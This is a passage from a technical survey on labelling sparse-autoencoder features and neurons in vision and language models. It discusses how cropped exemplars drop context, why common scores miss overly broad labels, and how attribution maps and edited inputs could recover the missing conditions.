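Such a rule is useful because topic labels are easy to write and often wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature that Neuronpedia labels broadly as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all. A better label named the Dart programming language and two objects that appear in its code, and texts written from it activated the feature strongly. This is contextual bias in text, because the first label described the topic of the passages rather than what the feature responded to.

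The better label in this example still describes a context, but a narrower one. In a second example from *SAEExplainer*, the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, but Neuronpedia's label was "third-person singular verbs", which is local but far too broad. In both cases the original label failed because it covered too much. A filter that penalises topics would catch the first failure but might also reject an accurate topic label. Checking whether a label predicts where the feature does not activate would be a fairer way to separate accurate labels from overly broad ones.

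The filter also affects the evaluation. Meng and colleagues train on up to 48,000 filtered labels per SAE and test on features that passed the same filter or a stricter one. Their best system agrees with the reference label for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. If the filter removes most features that track a whole passage, we can infer little from those figures about how well the system labels such features. The comparison is also lenient, because a label counts as a match even when it is broader or narrower than the reference, so "return" would match "return in Go code".

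The trained model is never given excerpts, so it could in principle name a condition that they hide. But it learns what a good label looks like from labels that explainers wrote from excerpts. In the published examples where its label differs from Neuronpedia's, its label is closer to the local word, such as "forever" where Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The narrower label seems right there, because the feature's strongest activation is always on "forever", but a label that narrow would be wrong for a feature of the whole passage.

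### What carries over from images

Context dependence comes from attention in language models, as it does in vision transformers. Both also have features that depend on position, and a crop doesn't show where it came from unless the pipeline records it.

Direction matters more in text than in images, where the missing evidence can be on any side. In most models that generate text, later tokens cannot affect an activation, so half of an excerpt centred on the firing token had no influence on it. Moving the window back would show the explainer twice as much possible evidence without lengthening the excerpt. But the text that follows can reveal what the model was about to predict. Neuronpedia describes a feature that an older method labelled "citation numbers". A newer method, which also lists the token after each peak, labelled it "say 8" because that token was always "8". An explainer therefore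 needs the earlier text to see why a feature fired and sometimes needs the next token to see what it does.

Text also repeats itself. A French document is French throughout, and code has signs of its language on nearly every line, so a short excerpt often contains some of the relevant context. A crop for the grass neuron contains none if the only cow is on the far side of the picture. Short text excerpts are most likely to hide the context for features that depend on a single earlier event, such as the first mention of a phrase or the last line break, or on occasional clues, like British spellings.

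Showing the whole input is also less practical for text than for images. A person can take in a photograph at a glance, and an explainer can compare 15 of them. Forty texts of 1,024 tokens come to about 41,000 tokens, and the relevant clue may be a single word. Some selection is unavoidable, but excerpts could be chosen to show the text that the feature depends on instead of the text where it activates. That text could be found, for example, by tracing the activation to earlier tokens or by deleting parts of the input and checking whether the feature still activates.

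The percentages for image features don't carry over either. Han and colleagues' hand count found up to 14% non-local features in one layer of CLIP, but there seems to be no comparable count for a language model. Gibson reports hundreds of context-sensitive neurons in a layer of about 3,000, but that number depends on an adjustable threshold, which Gibson set to select at least 100. Many of these neurons also respond to topics such as religion or astronomy, which a short excerpt would probably reveal. An estimate of context loss in language models would have to count only the features whose labels change when the explainer sees more of the preceding text.

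## Do the usual scores detect a label that leaves out context?

Most labelling systems score their labels, and a score could reveal that crops have made a label too broad, but only if the test includes hard negatives, which are inputs that fit the label but don't activate the feature. For the label "grass", these are lawns without animals. The person or model that applies the label to the test inputs must also be able to see the context that the label leaves out. Many common scores fail at least one of these conditions.

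### How the scores work

In the simplest method, people look at a feature's top exemplars and rate how well the label describes them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the label. It ignores precision, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

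$TP$ is the number of inputs that fit the label and activate the feature, $FN$ is the number that activate the feature but don't fit the label, and $FP$ is the number that fit the label but don't activate the feature. Leaving context out of the label adds to $FP$, which does not affect recall.

In detection scoring, a language model uses the label to pick out the active inputs from a mix of active and inactive ones. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the right ones. Paulo and colleagues score each label on 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts.

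Bills and colleagues introduced simulation, in which a model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Simulation is expensive, so researchers usually run it on a small sample that mixes top-activating excerpts with random ones. Paulo and colleagues estimate that even its cheaper form costs about $3,600 per 100,000 features, compared with about $590 for detection with the same judge.

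Correlation can also cover a whole dataset of $n$ inputs:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\sigma_c}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's activation on input $i$, $c_i$ is how well the label fits that input, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) calculates this score for images, using SigLIP, an image-and-text model, to estimate the probability that a label fits each whole image.

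*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of what the label describes, then checks whether the feature activates more strongly on those pictures than on ordinary photographs.

### One label on 1,000 images

Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain grass, and a feature fires only on the 50 of these that also contain animals. Suppose also that the judge sees whole images and makes no mistakes. The label "grass" gets very different scores depending on the scoring method, while "grass near animals" gets a perfect score with every method.

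| Score | "Grass" | "Grass near animals" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top exemplars that fit | 100% | 100% |
| Detection, 50 active and 50 random inactive images | 92% | 100% |
| Detection, 50 active images and 50 lawns without animals | 50% | 100% |
| Correlation, half top images and half random images | 0.86 | 1 |
| Correlation, all 1,000 images | 0.46 | 1 |
| Precision, all 1,000 images | 25% | 100% |

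The 92% comes from the small number of lawns among the random inactive images. Of the 950 inactive images, 150 contain grass, so a random sample of 50 includes about eight. The judge gets those eight wrong and the other 92 images right. When a label fits every active input, and the test has equal numbers of active and inactive inputs, detection accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{h}{2},$$

where $h$ is the share of the inactive inputs that fit the label.

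The problem is worse for rarer features. If only 20 of the 1,000 images contained grass and the feature fired on five of them, the precision of "grass" would still be 25%, but its detection score with random inactive images would rise to over 99%. Most SAE features are much rarer than this. Paulo and colleagues put the share of text that activates an SAE feature below 0.01%. A random inactive excerpt is therefore unlikely to be a hard negative unless the label describes something common.

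*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 scores for this weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues took a correct label, doubled the number of inputs marked as fitting it by adding random ones, and checked whether each score fell by more than 0.001. Over the whole dataset, correlation fell for 99.9% of real neurons and precision for 99.8%. Recall never fell. Correlation on a sample of top and random inputs fell for only 60%, and AUC for 59%. AUC is the chance that a random active input fits the label better than a random inactive one, so it has much the same weakness as detection with random inactive inputs.

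The results were essentially the same when the researchers used real broader categories instead of random extra inputs, which may seem a poor stand-in for empty lawns. They also count missing context as an example of this failure, since the label "bird" is too general for a neuron that responds to flying birds. However, a score needs to drop only slightly to pass the test, so it can pass and still hardly separate the two labels.

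### Where to find hard negatives

One approach takes inactive inputs from similar features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels on random inactive excerpts and also on up to 50 harder ones, in which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction fires. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a discrimination score based on the features whose activations overlap most with those of the feature under test:

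$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big].$$

The sum runs over $k$ similar features $g$. The text $t^+$ activates the feature under test, $t^-$ activates $g$, and $J$ is the judge's estimate, based on the label, of the probability that the feature under test fires. With eight similar features, the score takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score.

Negatives drawn from similar features reveal a label's error only if one of those features fires on inputs where the label is wrong. The paper measures overlap as the number of inputs that activate both features divided by the number that activate either. In the 1,000-image example, a feature for all grass has an overlap of 50/200, or 0.25, with the grass neuron. A cow feature that fires on 60 images, including 40 of the neuron's 50, ranks higher, with an overlap of 40/70, or 0.57. Its other 20 images might show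 cows on sand or in barns, where the label "grass" correctly predicts that the neuron won't fire. If all the chosen features were like the cow feature, "grass" would get a high score.

A more direct method is to search a large dataset for inputs that fit the label but don't activate the feature. These hard negatives would include the empty lawns, and they are the best way to find out what a label leaves out. But the resulting detection score would be a poor measure of how serious the omission is. If every negative fits the label, the score is 50% whether the dataset contains 150 such images or only a handful. Precision is best for measuring this because it also counts the inputs where the label is right.

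### When the judge sees only the crop

Hard negatives don't help if the judge looks at the same crops as the explainer. Suppose the judge sees the 50 active images as crops that show grass but no animals. The label "grass" fits all of them and still scores at least 92% with random inactive images. The correct label, "grass near animals", doesn't fit any of the crops, so the judge rejects every input and the label scores 50%. A researcher who used this score to choose between the labels would pick the wrong one.

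In text, short excerpts have the same effect when the relevant words come before the excerpt. Fuzzing has a further weakness, because it tests which tokens are active within an excerpt. For the neuron that fires on "return" only in Go code, the judge can use the label "the keyword return" to find the right token in every active excerpt. Paulo and colleagues note that labels that identify the right tokens but not the right contexts can score well on fuzzing and less well on detection, especially when the tokens are common. A large gap between the two scores is therefore a quick warning of missing context, as long as the excerpts are long enough to show it.

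Fuzzing scores also agreed best with human ratings. Across 81 labels, their rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the raters judged how well each label related to the text they were shown, so they could have overlooked missing context too, and their agreement with fuzzing doesn't show that fuzzing detects it.

Meng and colleagues' filter favours local labels. It also checks each label only against excerpts that activate the feature, so it measures only recall.

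### Images generated from the label

CoSy creates its own test cases, so it doesn't depend on crops. If the label is "grass", the text-to-image model will probably draw mostly empty lawns, which are the hard negatives that a random sample lacks. Kopf and colleagues average the feature's activation over each image and compare the $m$ generated images with $n$ ordinary ones in two ways:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a}\sum_{b}\mathbf{1}[a<b], \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar b-\bar a}{s_a}.$$

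Here $a$ is the activation on an ordinary image, $b$ is the activation on a generated one, and $s_a$ is the standard deviation of $a$. AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the feature more. MAD, the mean activation difference, also reflects the size of the difference.

The choice between AUC and MAD matters for a feature that responds weakly without its context. Suppose the grass neuron has an average activation of 8 on grass with animals, 1 on empty lawns and 0 on everything else, and that the 1,000 images serve as the ordinary ones. If the label "grass" produces only images of empty lawns, each one activates the neuron more than the 800 images without grass do, so the AUC is 0.80, compared with 0.95 for the correct label. With MAD, "grass" scores about 0.26 and the correct label about 4.3. A reader who saw only the AUC of 0.80 might well accept "grass" as a good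 label.

Kopf and colleagues checked their method, CoSy, on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. For one network, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and random labels 0.47. This shows that CoSy can detect a completely wrong label, which is much easier than detecting an incomplete one.

The prompt can also affect the score. Kopf and colleagues found that close-up prompts gave realistic pictures of objects, while general prompts such as "photo of" worked better for scenes. A general photo of grass is more likely than a close-up to include a cow, and each cow that the prompt didn't mention raises the incomplete label's score.

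Scores based on generated images can miss that a label is too narrow, which is the opposite of the error that top exemplars miss. If a feature responds to any animal on grass, images generated from the label "brown cows on a lawn" would still activate it strongly, because none of them show what the label wrongly excludes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* therefore recommends combining precision from generated images with recall from real ones.

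### Examples from every activation level

Showing the explainer different examples might prevent some of these mistakes. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the strongest excerpts with labels written from a sample of all activation levels. Labels from the strongest excerpts were more concise and better at rejecting inactive text, but they missed more of the weaker activations. Labels from the wider sample had higher average fuzzing and detection scores, although some were too broad. The researchers took ten test excerpts from each tenth of the activation range, because testing only on the strongest excerpts would have hidden this difference.

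For the grass neuron, a wider sample would include empty lawns with an activation of 1, which would cast doubt on the label "grass" if the explainer saw the whole images. If it saw only crops, it would get similar patches of grass with very different activations. It might then infer that something was missing, but it couldn't tell what. If a feature doesn't activate at all on empty lawns, a sample of its weak activations won't include them, so the explainer would need inactive images as well.

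Weaker activations also matter because the network uses them. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero and measured how accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 ImageNet images. They then calculated how much of each neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

| Images included | Share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 1.522% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
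| Top 50% | 77.46% |

The top 15 images, the number MILAN uses, have about nine times the effect of 15 average images, but they are too few to account for much of the total effect. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A label based on its top images could be accurate for those images and still miss most of what the neuron contributes.

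Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", fitted to its activations on all images. For the grass neuron, this could add animals to the label. But a sum can't represent that both are necessary, so "grass + animal" would also predict some activation for an empty lawn or a cow in a barn.

### What human raters see

The label people prefer can depend on how researchers display the exemplars. Bai and colleagues showed raters the ten images that activated each neuron most, whole and without highlighting, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well each of four labels described the images. For a ResNet-50, labels from Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15, those from CLIP-Dissect 3.67, MILAN 3.21 and Network Dissection 3.14.

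If all ten pictures showed cows in a field, a rater who saw whole images could give full marks to "grass", "cows" or "cows on grass", because the images don't show where the neuron fires or which pictures of grass don't activate it. If the rater saw masked images instead, "grass" would fit best and "cows on grass" would look wrong. Whole images are therefore suitable for rating systems that label whole images, while MILAN should be rated with masked ones.

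The way the images are ranked also affects the comparison. Bai and colleagues ranked them by mean activation, as CLIP-Dissect does, and acknowledge that ranking by maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better. They know of no display that is fair to every method and advise readers to take such comparisons "with a grain of salt".

Comparing labels with descriptions that people have already written avoids a new rating study, but those descriptions depend on how the images were shown to the annotators. MILAN's annotators described only the marked regions, so the reference description for the grass neuron would be "grass", and a label that also mentioned the animals would probably score lower.

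Bai and colleagues found an even more basic problem with these annotations. They selected 103 neurons in a ResNet-152 for which at least two of the three annotators roughly agreed, then measured how similar labels were to the annotations. Labelling every neuron "depictions" gave a higher average similarity than any of the three labelling systems.

| Similarity measure | "Depictions" | Describe-and-Dissect | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect |
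|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.786 | 0.777 | 0.770 | 0.739 |
| MPNet | 0.250 | 0.109 | 0.139 | 0.197 |
| BERTScore | 0.854 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

On the MPNet measure, which compares sentences by meaning, "depictions" was about twice as similar to the annotations as the annotations were to each other (0.250 compared with 0.122). Bai and colleagues suspect that annotators' descriptions vary so much that a vague word comes closest to all of them. A score that is higher for "depictions" than for a real description can't show whether a label should mention animals.

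### Correlation judged by people

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used human judgements to estimate the correlation between a label and a neuron's activations over a whole dataset. Raters looked at 15 images at a time and picked the ones that fit the label, without seeing the activations or any highlighting. The researchers then compared these choices with the activations. This removes much of the display problem, because raters no longer have to guess what a set of exemplars has in common.

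Having people check every image would cost about $600 for one label on one neuron, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). To avoid this cost, the researchers chose images with a high expected influence on the correlation and corrected for this choice in the calculation. In the 1,000-image example, the earlier version's formula would make an empty lawn about four times as likely to be chosen as an inactive image without grass, so the method tends to pick hard negatives. The final study used 180 images per neuron and three raters per image.

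The best labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2. The incomplete label "grass" gets 0.46 in the example, so a label can leave out an essential condition and still score well by current standards. The comparison is rough because rater errors lower the measured correlations. In a trial, raters made errors about 13% of the time. A single rater with that error rate would lower the score for "grass near animals" from 1 to about 0.43, and the score for "grass" from 0.46 to about 0.30.

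Describe-and-Dissect had beaten CLIP-Dissect when people rated top images, but in this study it had the lower average correlation of the two. The researchers ran Describe-and-Dissect with a different language model, which may explain part of the change. Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng's method, did best even when limited to one concept per neuron. It had an advantage in this test because it was the only method fitted to the whole range of activations.

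These low correlations don't show that context loss is common. Oikarinen and colleagues blame the weak results of the systems based on language models partly on labels that are too specific because they describe only the strongest activations. Such labels have the opposite problem from labels that leave out context, but they lower the correlation in the same way. A low score can also mean that the feature has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scores based on labels mix the quality of the label with the interpretability of the feature.

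Separate precision and recall scores help to tell these cases apart. "Grass" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%, which is typical of a label that is too broad. A label that is too specific has high precision and low recall, and a feature without a clear meaning is likely to score low on both. Low precision doesn't prove that context is missing, because the label might just be vague. But researchers can examine the false positives, here 150 lawns, and anyone who compared these in full with the 50 active images would probably notice the animals.

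## Can attribution maps recover the missing context?

Low precision suggests a label leaves something out, but it doesn't show what. An attribution map might, because it can also highlight places where the feature doesn't fire. For the grass neuron, a good map would be bright on the cows as well as the grass, so an explainer who saw it next to the activation map would have a reason to mention animals.

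### Tracing one activation back to the image

Han and colleagues turn this idea into a method they call Causal Feature Explanation, which they also used for their hand count of non-local features. It has four steps:

1. Take an image that strongly activates an SAE feature and find the token where the activation peaks.
2. Treat that one activation as the number to explain.
3. Trace it back through the SAE encoder, then through the transformer's layers to the image.
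4. Give each image patch a score for its share of the activation.

For feature $k$ on image $I$, the result is

$$\mathrm{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\ A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\},$$

where $z_k$ is the activation and $A$ is the score of patch $p$. ERF stands for effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues measured a typical region for a neuron, but this map belongs to one feature in one image.

For "Despair", the map pointed from a patch of floor to the spilled pills. A map can also help when the strongest patches already look sensible. Kim and colleagues describe a feature whose top patches come from scenes with armoured knights, so it could respond to the knight, the armour or the setting. The attribution maps concentrate on the metal, so the researchers named the feature "Knight Armor".

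### Four ways to score a patch

Han and colleagues compare four methods of calculating $A$. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the activation changes when a patch changes slightly. Gradients fail when an activation has levelled off. Suppose a cow fades in from black, and a feature's activation rises steadily to 8 by the halfway point and then stays there. Once the cow is fully visible, a small change makes no difference, so the gradient is zero even though the feature would not activate without the cow.

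Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient over the whole fade from a blank image to the real one:

$$A_p = x_p \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k(\alpha x)}{\partial x_p}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $x_p$ is the content of patch $p$, and $\alpha x$ is the image at a fraction $\alpha$ of its full strength. In the example, the gradient is 16 during the first half of the fade and 0 during the second, so the cow's score is 8, the full activation. But the score depends on the choice of blank image. If the blank image is black, a black cow gets a score of zero because its pixels never change.

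KernelSHAP hides random sets of patches, records the activation each time and fits a weighted sum to the results, with one score per patch. Each score approximates a Shapley value, the average change in activation when that patch is added, over every possible order of adding the patches. An image with 256 patches has about $10^{77}$ sets of patches to hide, so the method can try only a tiny fraction of them. The masking maps that Fel and colleagues made for "Elsewhere" features are similar in principle.

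Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the activation among its inputs, one layer at a time. If input $i$ adds $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, whose inputs add up to $z_j$, it receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

of the neuron's relevance $R_j$. For example, if three inputs add 10, 4 and −6 to a neuron with an activation of 8, their relevance is 10, 4 and −6. The total is still 8, so nothing gets lost on the way back to the image. An attention layer needs further rules because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. An attention-aware version called AttnLRP supplies them, so that relevance can pass from a grass token to the cow patches it drew on.

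AttnLRP scores every number in the list that represents a patch. To get one score per patch, Kim and colleagues take the overall magnitude of these scores, which discards their signs. A patch that lowered the activation can then look as important as one that raised it, and an explainer can't tell them apart.

### The insertion test

To check the maps, Han and colleagues start with a blank image and add patches from the original, most important first. They measure how quickly the activation returns, using the area under the curve. In a hypothetical example with four patches, adding them in attribution order might restore 50%, 100%, 100% and 100% of the activation, an average of 87.5%. Adding them in activation order might start with irrelevant floor and restore 0%, 0%, 50% and 100%, an average of 37.5%.

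Across CLIP's layers, restoring image regions in order of attribution recovered a feature's activation faster than restoring them in order of activation, and AttnLRP did best of the four attribution methods. Attribution order helped modestly even for features whose evidence lies where they fire. In their follow-up, Kim and colleagues found that integrated gradients did almost as well as AttnLRP.

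An advantage of the test is that it measures real activations. If a few patches of pills on a blank canvas restore most of the activation, those patches are enough to drive the feature in that setting, and the floor isn't needed. But the result doesn't show that the pills are necessary, because something else in the photograph might also have been enough. Removing patches from the full image in the same order would test whether the pills are necessary, but Han and colleagues report only insertion.

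A blank canvas, like grey surroundings, differs from the training images and could change where an encoder stores information about the whole picture. Activation order is also an easy baseline to beat for features that activate in a different place from their evidence. Comparing attribution order with an order that simply adds the main object first would be more informative.

Kim and colleagues describe the same method more cautiously. They keep its initials but rename it Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, call the insertion test a "proxy" for whether the patches are sufficient, and say they don't claim formal causal identification. This wording fits the evidence better than "causal" in the original name.

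### What a single score hides

An attribution map for "Despair" could highlight both the pills and the frowning face, but it couldn't show that both are necessary. The invented features below all have an activation of 8 when both are present, but they follow three different rules.

| Rule | Pills only | Face only | Both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 and 4 |
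| Either is enough | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 and 4 |
| The effects add up | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 and 4 |

An explainer would see the same map in all three cases, although the correct labels differ. The individual steps of an insertion test would distinguish the cases, because adding the pills first gives an activation of 0, 8 or 4, depending on the case. Averaging the curves over many images and features hides this difference. Determining which label is correct requires a test that changes one element at a time.

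Scores can also understate the effect of removing something. If the grass neuron is silent without grass, the Shapley values are 4.5 for the grass and 3.5 for the animals. Removing the animals lowers the activation from 8 to 1, a drop of 7, which is twice their score.

Using an attribution map to make a new crop can remove the context again. Suppose the neuron's 4.5 points for grass come from three patches with 1.5 each, and its 3.5 points for the cows come from 35 patches with 0.1 each. A crop that keeps only patches with at least half the highest score contains grass but no cows. Lowering the cutoff to 1% of the highest score would keep the cows.

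In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use a 1% cutoff. They crop the images that activate a neuron most, represent each crop with a model such as CLIP, average the results and pick the closest label from a list. They had no suitable relevance method for vision transformers, so they used enlarged spatial maps. This brings back the assumption that a token's evidence lies at its own position.

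The best attribution method depends on the task. AttnLRP was best for SAE features in CLIP, but integrated gradients were best when Kim and colleagues traced concepts between the layers of a ResNet-50. When they traced the class predictions of another convolutional network, VGG16, back to pixels, integrated gradients scored −0.017 for faithfulness and plain gradients scored 0.093, where higher is better. They also found that nearly invisible changes to an image could alter several methods' maps while leaving the prediction almost the same. No method is reliably the best, so if two methods highlight different objects, a researcher needs to run an insertion test on that feature.

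### From where to what

Even an accurate map leaves the explainer to work out which property of the highlighted area matters. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a map for a classifier's prediction of "Northern Flicker", a type of woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, with its black eye and red stripe, but doesn't show whether colour or shape was decisive.

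Their method, concept relevance propagation, sends relevance back from the prediction but lets it pass only through chosen features:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_j\,R_j,$$

where $\delta_j$ is 1 for a chosen feature and 0 for the others in its layer. This gives a separate map for each feature. One feature for red spots and another for black eyes both point to the woodpecker's head, while two features for dots point to its body.

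The same approach can break a feature down into features from earlier layers. Achtibat and colleagues start from a neuron they call "animal on branch" and trace its relevance back to neurons for horizontal wood, a brown knobbly texture, colourful feathers and colourful threads. For the grass neuron, a list that contained both grass and fur would be a much clearer hint than a bright area on a map, but the earlier features would also need correct labels.

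Achtibat and colleagues also use relevance to select exemplars, ranking images by how much a feature contributed to a prediction instead of how strongly it fired. In a VGG16 network, they examined several neurons that respond to a watermark on photographs of safes. The images with the highest activations suggested white strokes, but those with the highest relevance suggested white strokes in written characters.

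The second description includes more of the surrounding pattern, but it is based on relevance, which depends on the class being predicted. One of the watermark neurons also helps to recognise pumas by their whiskers and spiderwebs by their threads. "White strokes" may therefore be the better label for what activates it, while "lettering" describes how the classifier uses it for safes. The method also needs a prediction to start from, which an encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2 doesn't have until someone chooses a task. For the grass neuron, new exemplars would help little, because the full images with the highest activations already contain animals.

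### Building whole-image features from local ones

Features on the class token have no crop, so a list of local features that contribute to them is especially useful. Gu and colleagues produce one by combining gradients with an SAE trained on patches. They score patch feature $k$ as

$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \left| z_{p,k}\; g_p^{\mathsf T} w_k \right|,$$

where $z_{p,k}$ is its activation at patch $p$, $w_k$ is its direction, and $g_p$ is the gradient of the class-token feature at that patch. A high score means that the patch feature is active and that changing it would affect the class-token feature. For one class-token feature, the highest-scoring patch features tracked an object's presence, colour and shape.

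They then pushed the patches along the combined directions of the highest-scoring features, turned the result into an image and ran the encoder on it. The class-token feature moved in the intended direction 87.0% of the time. This is good evidence that the traced features influence the class-token feature as a group, but it doesn't confirm that each one does.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, learn such links for a whole dictionary at once. They train one SAE on patches and another on the representation of the whole image. They average each local feature over all patches and predict the global features from these averages:

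$$\tilde z_G = \mathrm{ReLU}(C\bar z_L + b).$$

$C$ is a table of links between global and local features. It has no negative entries because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. About 99.5% of its entries are zero, so in the CLIP experiment each global feature links to about 40 of the 8,192 local features on average. The links reproduce roughly 80% of the variation in the global features.

Benou and Riklin Raviv tested whether the links made sense using photographs from 11 broad categories, such as birds, with object parts outlined. They found the global feature that best matched each category and the local feature that best matched each part, then checked whether $C$ linked the right pairs. With CLIP, the F1 score was 0.893, compared with 0.714 for links based on how often the features occur together. With DINOv2, the scores were 0.741 and 0.526. Using each local feature's maximum over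 patches instead of its average reduced the CLIP score to 0.36.

These tests provide little evidence about context. They don't score a link between "bird" and "branch", since a branch isn't part of a bird. In one study, 32 participants judged the learned links valid more often than links based on co-occurrence, but they were told to reject regions of irrelevant background. They would probably have rejected an "Elsewhere" feature even if the encoder relied on it.

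The table $C$ is also a prediction learned from data and doesn't trace the encoder's calculation. When Benou and Riklin Raviv suppressed a local feature for a snake's body, the probability of the predicted class fell by up to 16.7 percentage points on average. The change passed through $C$ and a classifier trained on the global features, so it shows that their model uses the link, but not whether CLIP itself does.

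The sum in the formula can partly express that two things are needed together. With a weight of 1 for both grass and animals and $b = -1.5$, an average activation of 1 for each gives 0.5, and either one alone gives 0. But a lawn with a grass average of 2 also gives 0.5 without any animals. And if the local feature labelled "grass" is itself context-dependent, the global feature inherits the wrong label.

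### Tracing text features to earlier tokens

In language models, attribution could identify evidence far outside a short excerpt. In the "chess board" example, a good map for the induction feature would highlight the first mention of the phrase. Han and colleagues suggest extending their method to text but don't test that extension.

*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) traces SAE features in language models used in clinical neuroscience. It applies six attribution methods in two steps, first from the SAE features to the encoder and then from the encoder to the input tokens. It calculates how much each token contributes to a set of features already found to be important. To label one feature, a researcher would have to start from that feature alone, because a combined score could mix the evidence for several features.

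A cruder approach is to cut off earlier text and see what changes. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compares GPT-2 Small's internal representation of a token with the one it produces when given only the last few tokens. The paper argues that SAE features form largely around common short sequences of tokens. For such features, a 32-token excerpt leaves out very little relevant context.

However, the similarity of whole representations is a weak test of whether a particular feature is preserved. Suppose a feature that depends on distant text adds a component that is one-tenth as long as the rest of the representation and at right angles to it. If shortening the text removes that component completely, the cosine similarity is still about 0.995. Detecting the loss requires measuring the feature's own activation.

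A labelling system could use attribution to build better excerpts, showing the firing token together with the ten earlier tokens that contributed most, each with a few neighbouring words and a mark where text is missing. This would work well for a repeated phrase but less well for Gibson's Commonwealth English neuron, because each British spelling contributes only a little and may not be among the top ten. Adding up each word's scores over many documents would probably reveal more.

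Current systems generally mark tokens by activation. For example, the filter that Meng and colleagues use marks the strongest span with one kind of bracket and other active tokens with another. One likely reason for not using attribution instead is the compute it requires. Tracing 40 excerpts for each of a million features would take at least 40 million backward passes through the language model, in addition to the compute needed to write the labels.

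### Do explainers write better labels with these maps?

There is little direct evidence that attribution maps recover the missing context. Han and colleagues show that attribution finds better patches, but they don't test how people label the same features with and without the maps. Names such as "Despair" and "Three" came from researchers who knew what the maps were for. The closest result is the improvement from attention heat maps in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, but attention weights are only one part of what an attribution method traces.

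How a map is drawn can also affect the result. When Gu and colleagues marked active regions with a coloured overlay instead of an outline, accuracy in their two-image test rose from 67.0% to 70.6%. The overlay showed activation, not attribution, but a study comparing activation and attribution maps would need to draw both in the same style.

Benou and Riklin Raviv test labels using a version of CLIP-Dissect that compares words with individual patches. For 40 object parts with known names, it chose the right name 45% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the original. It named the whole object instead of the part 20% of the time, compared with 27.5%. This reduces contextual bias, but the test used the outline of each part as a perfect feature, which depends on nothing outside that outline. For the grass neuron, matching words to the active patches would favour "grass".

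Achtibat and colleagues found that people can misread attribution maps. They trained one image classifier to rely on a black border and another to ignore it, then asked people whether the border had affected a prediction. People who saw integrated gradients correctly recognised an effect 53.7% of the time and correctly ruled one out 49.7% of the time, close to guessing, yet they were the most confident group. With concept relevance propagation, which adds example images to the maps, the figures were 89.1% and 72.6%, although people found these explanations the least clear. The study tested explanations of predictions, so it doesn't show how much the maps would help someone label a feature.

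Showing an attribution map without an activation map could cause a new mistake. If the cows are brighter than the grass on the attribution map, an explainer might write "cow" for a neuron that fires on the grass beside them. A fair test would therefore show full images with neither map, with each map alone, and with both. The artificial features proposed earlier for comparing crops with full images would suit this test because their rules are known and their Shapley values can be calculated exactly. If explainers given exact values for both the grass and the cows still wrote only "grass" or only "cow", a more accurate attribution method would not fix the labels.

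## Can edited inputs show which context a feature needs?

Two features can follow different rules for when they activate and still have attribution maps that give grass and cows the same scores. Changing one thing in the image at a time can distinguish those rules by showing how each change affects the activation.

### Four versions of one scene

Start with a photograph of cows in a meadow and make three edited copies. In one, hay bales replace the cows. In another, sand replaces the grass. The last copy has both changes. Then measure the feature's activation in all four images, at the position where it fired in the original. The interaction is

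$$I = f_{11} - f_{10} - f_{01} + f_{00},$$

where the first subscript is 1 if the image contains grass and the second is 1 if it contains animals. It measures how much of the activation appears only when the two occur together. The grass neuron has an activation of 8 with both and 1 on grass alone. If it also has an activation of 1 for animals on sand and 0 for neither, the interaction is $8 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 6$. Other results would support other labels.

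| Label | Both | Grass only | Animals only | Neither | Interaction |
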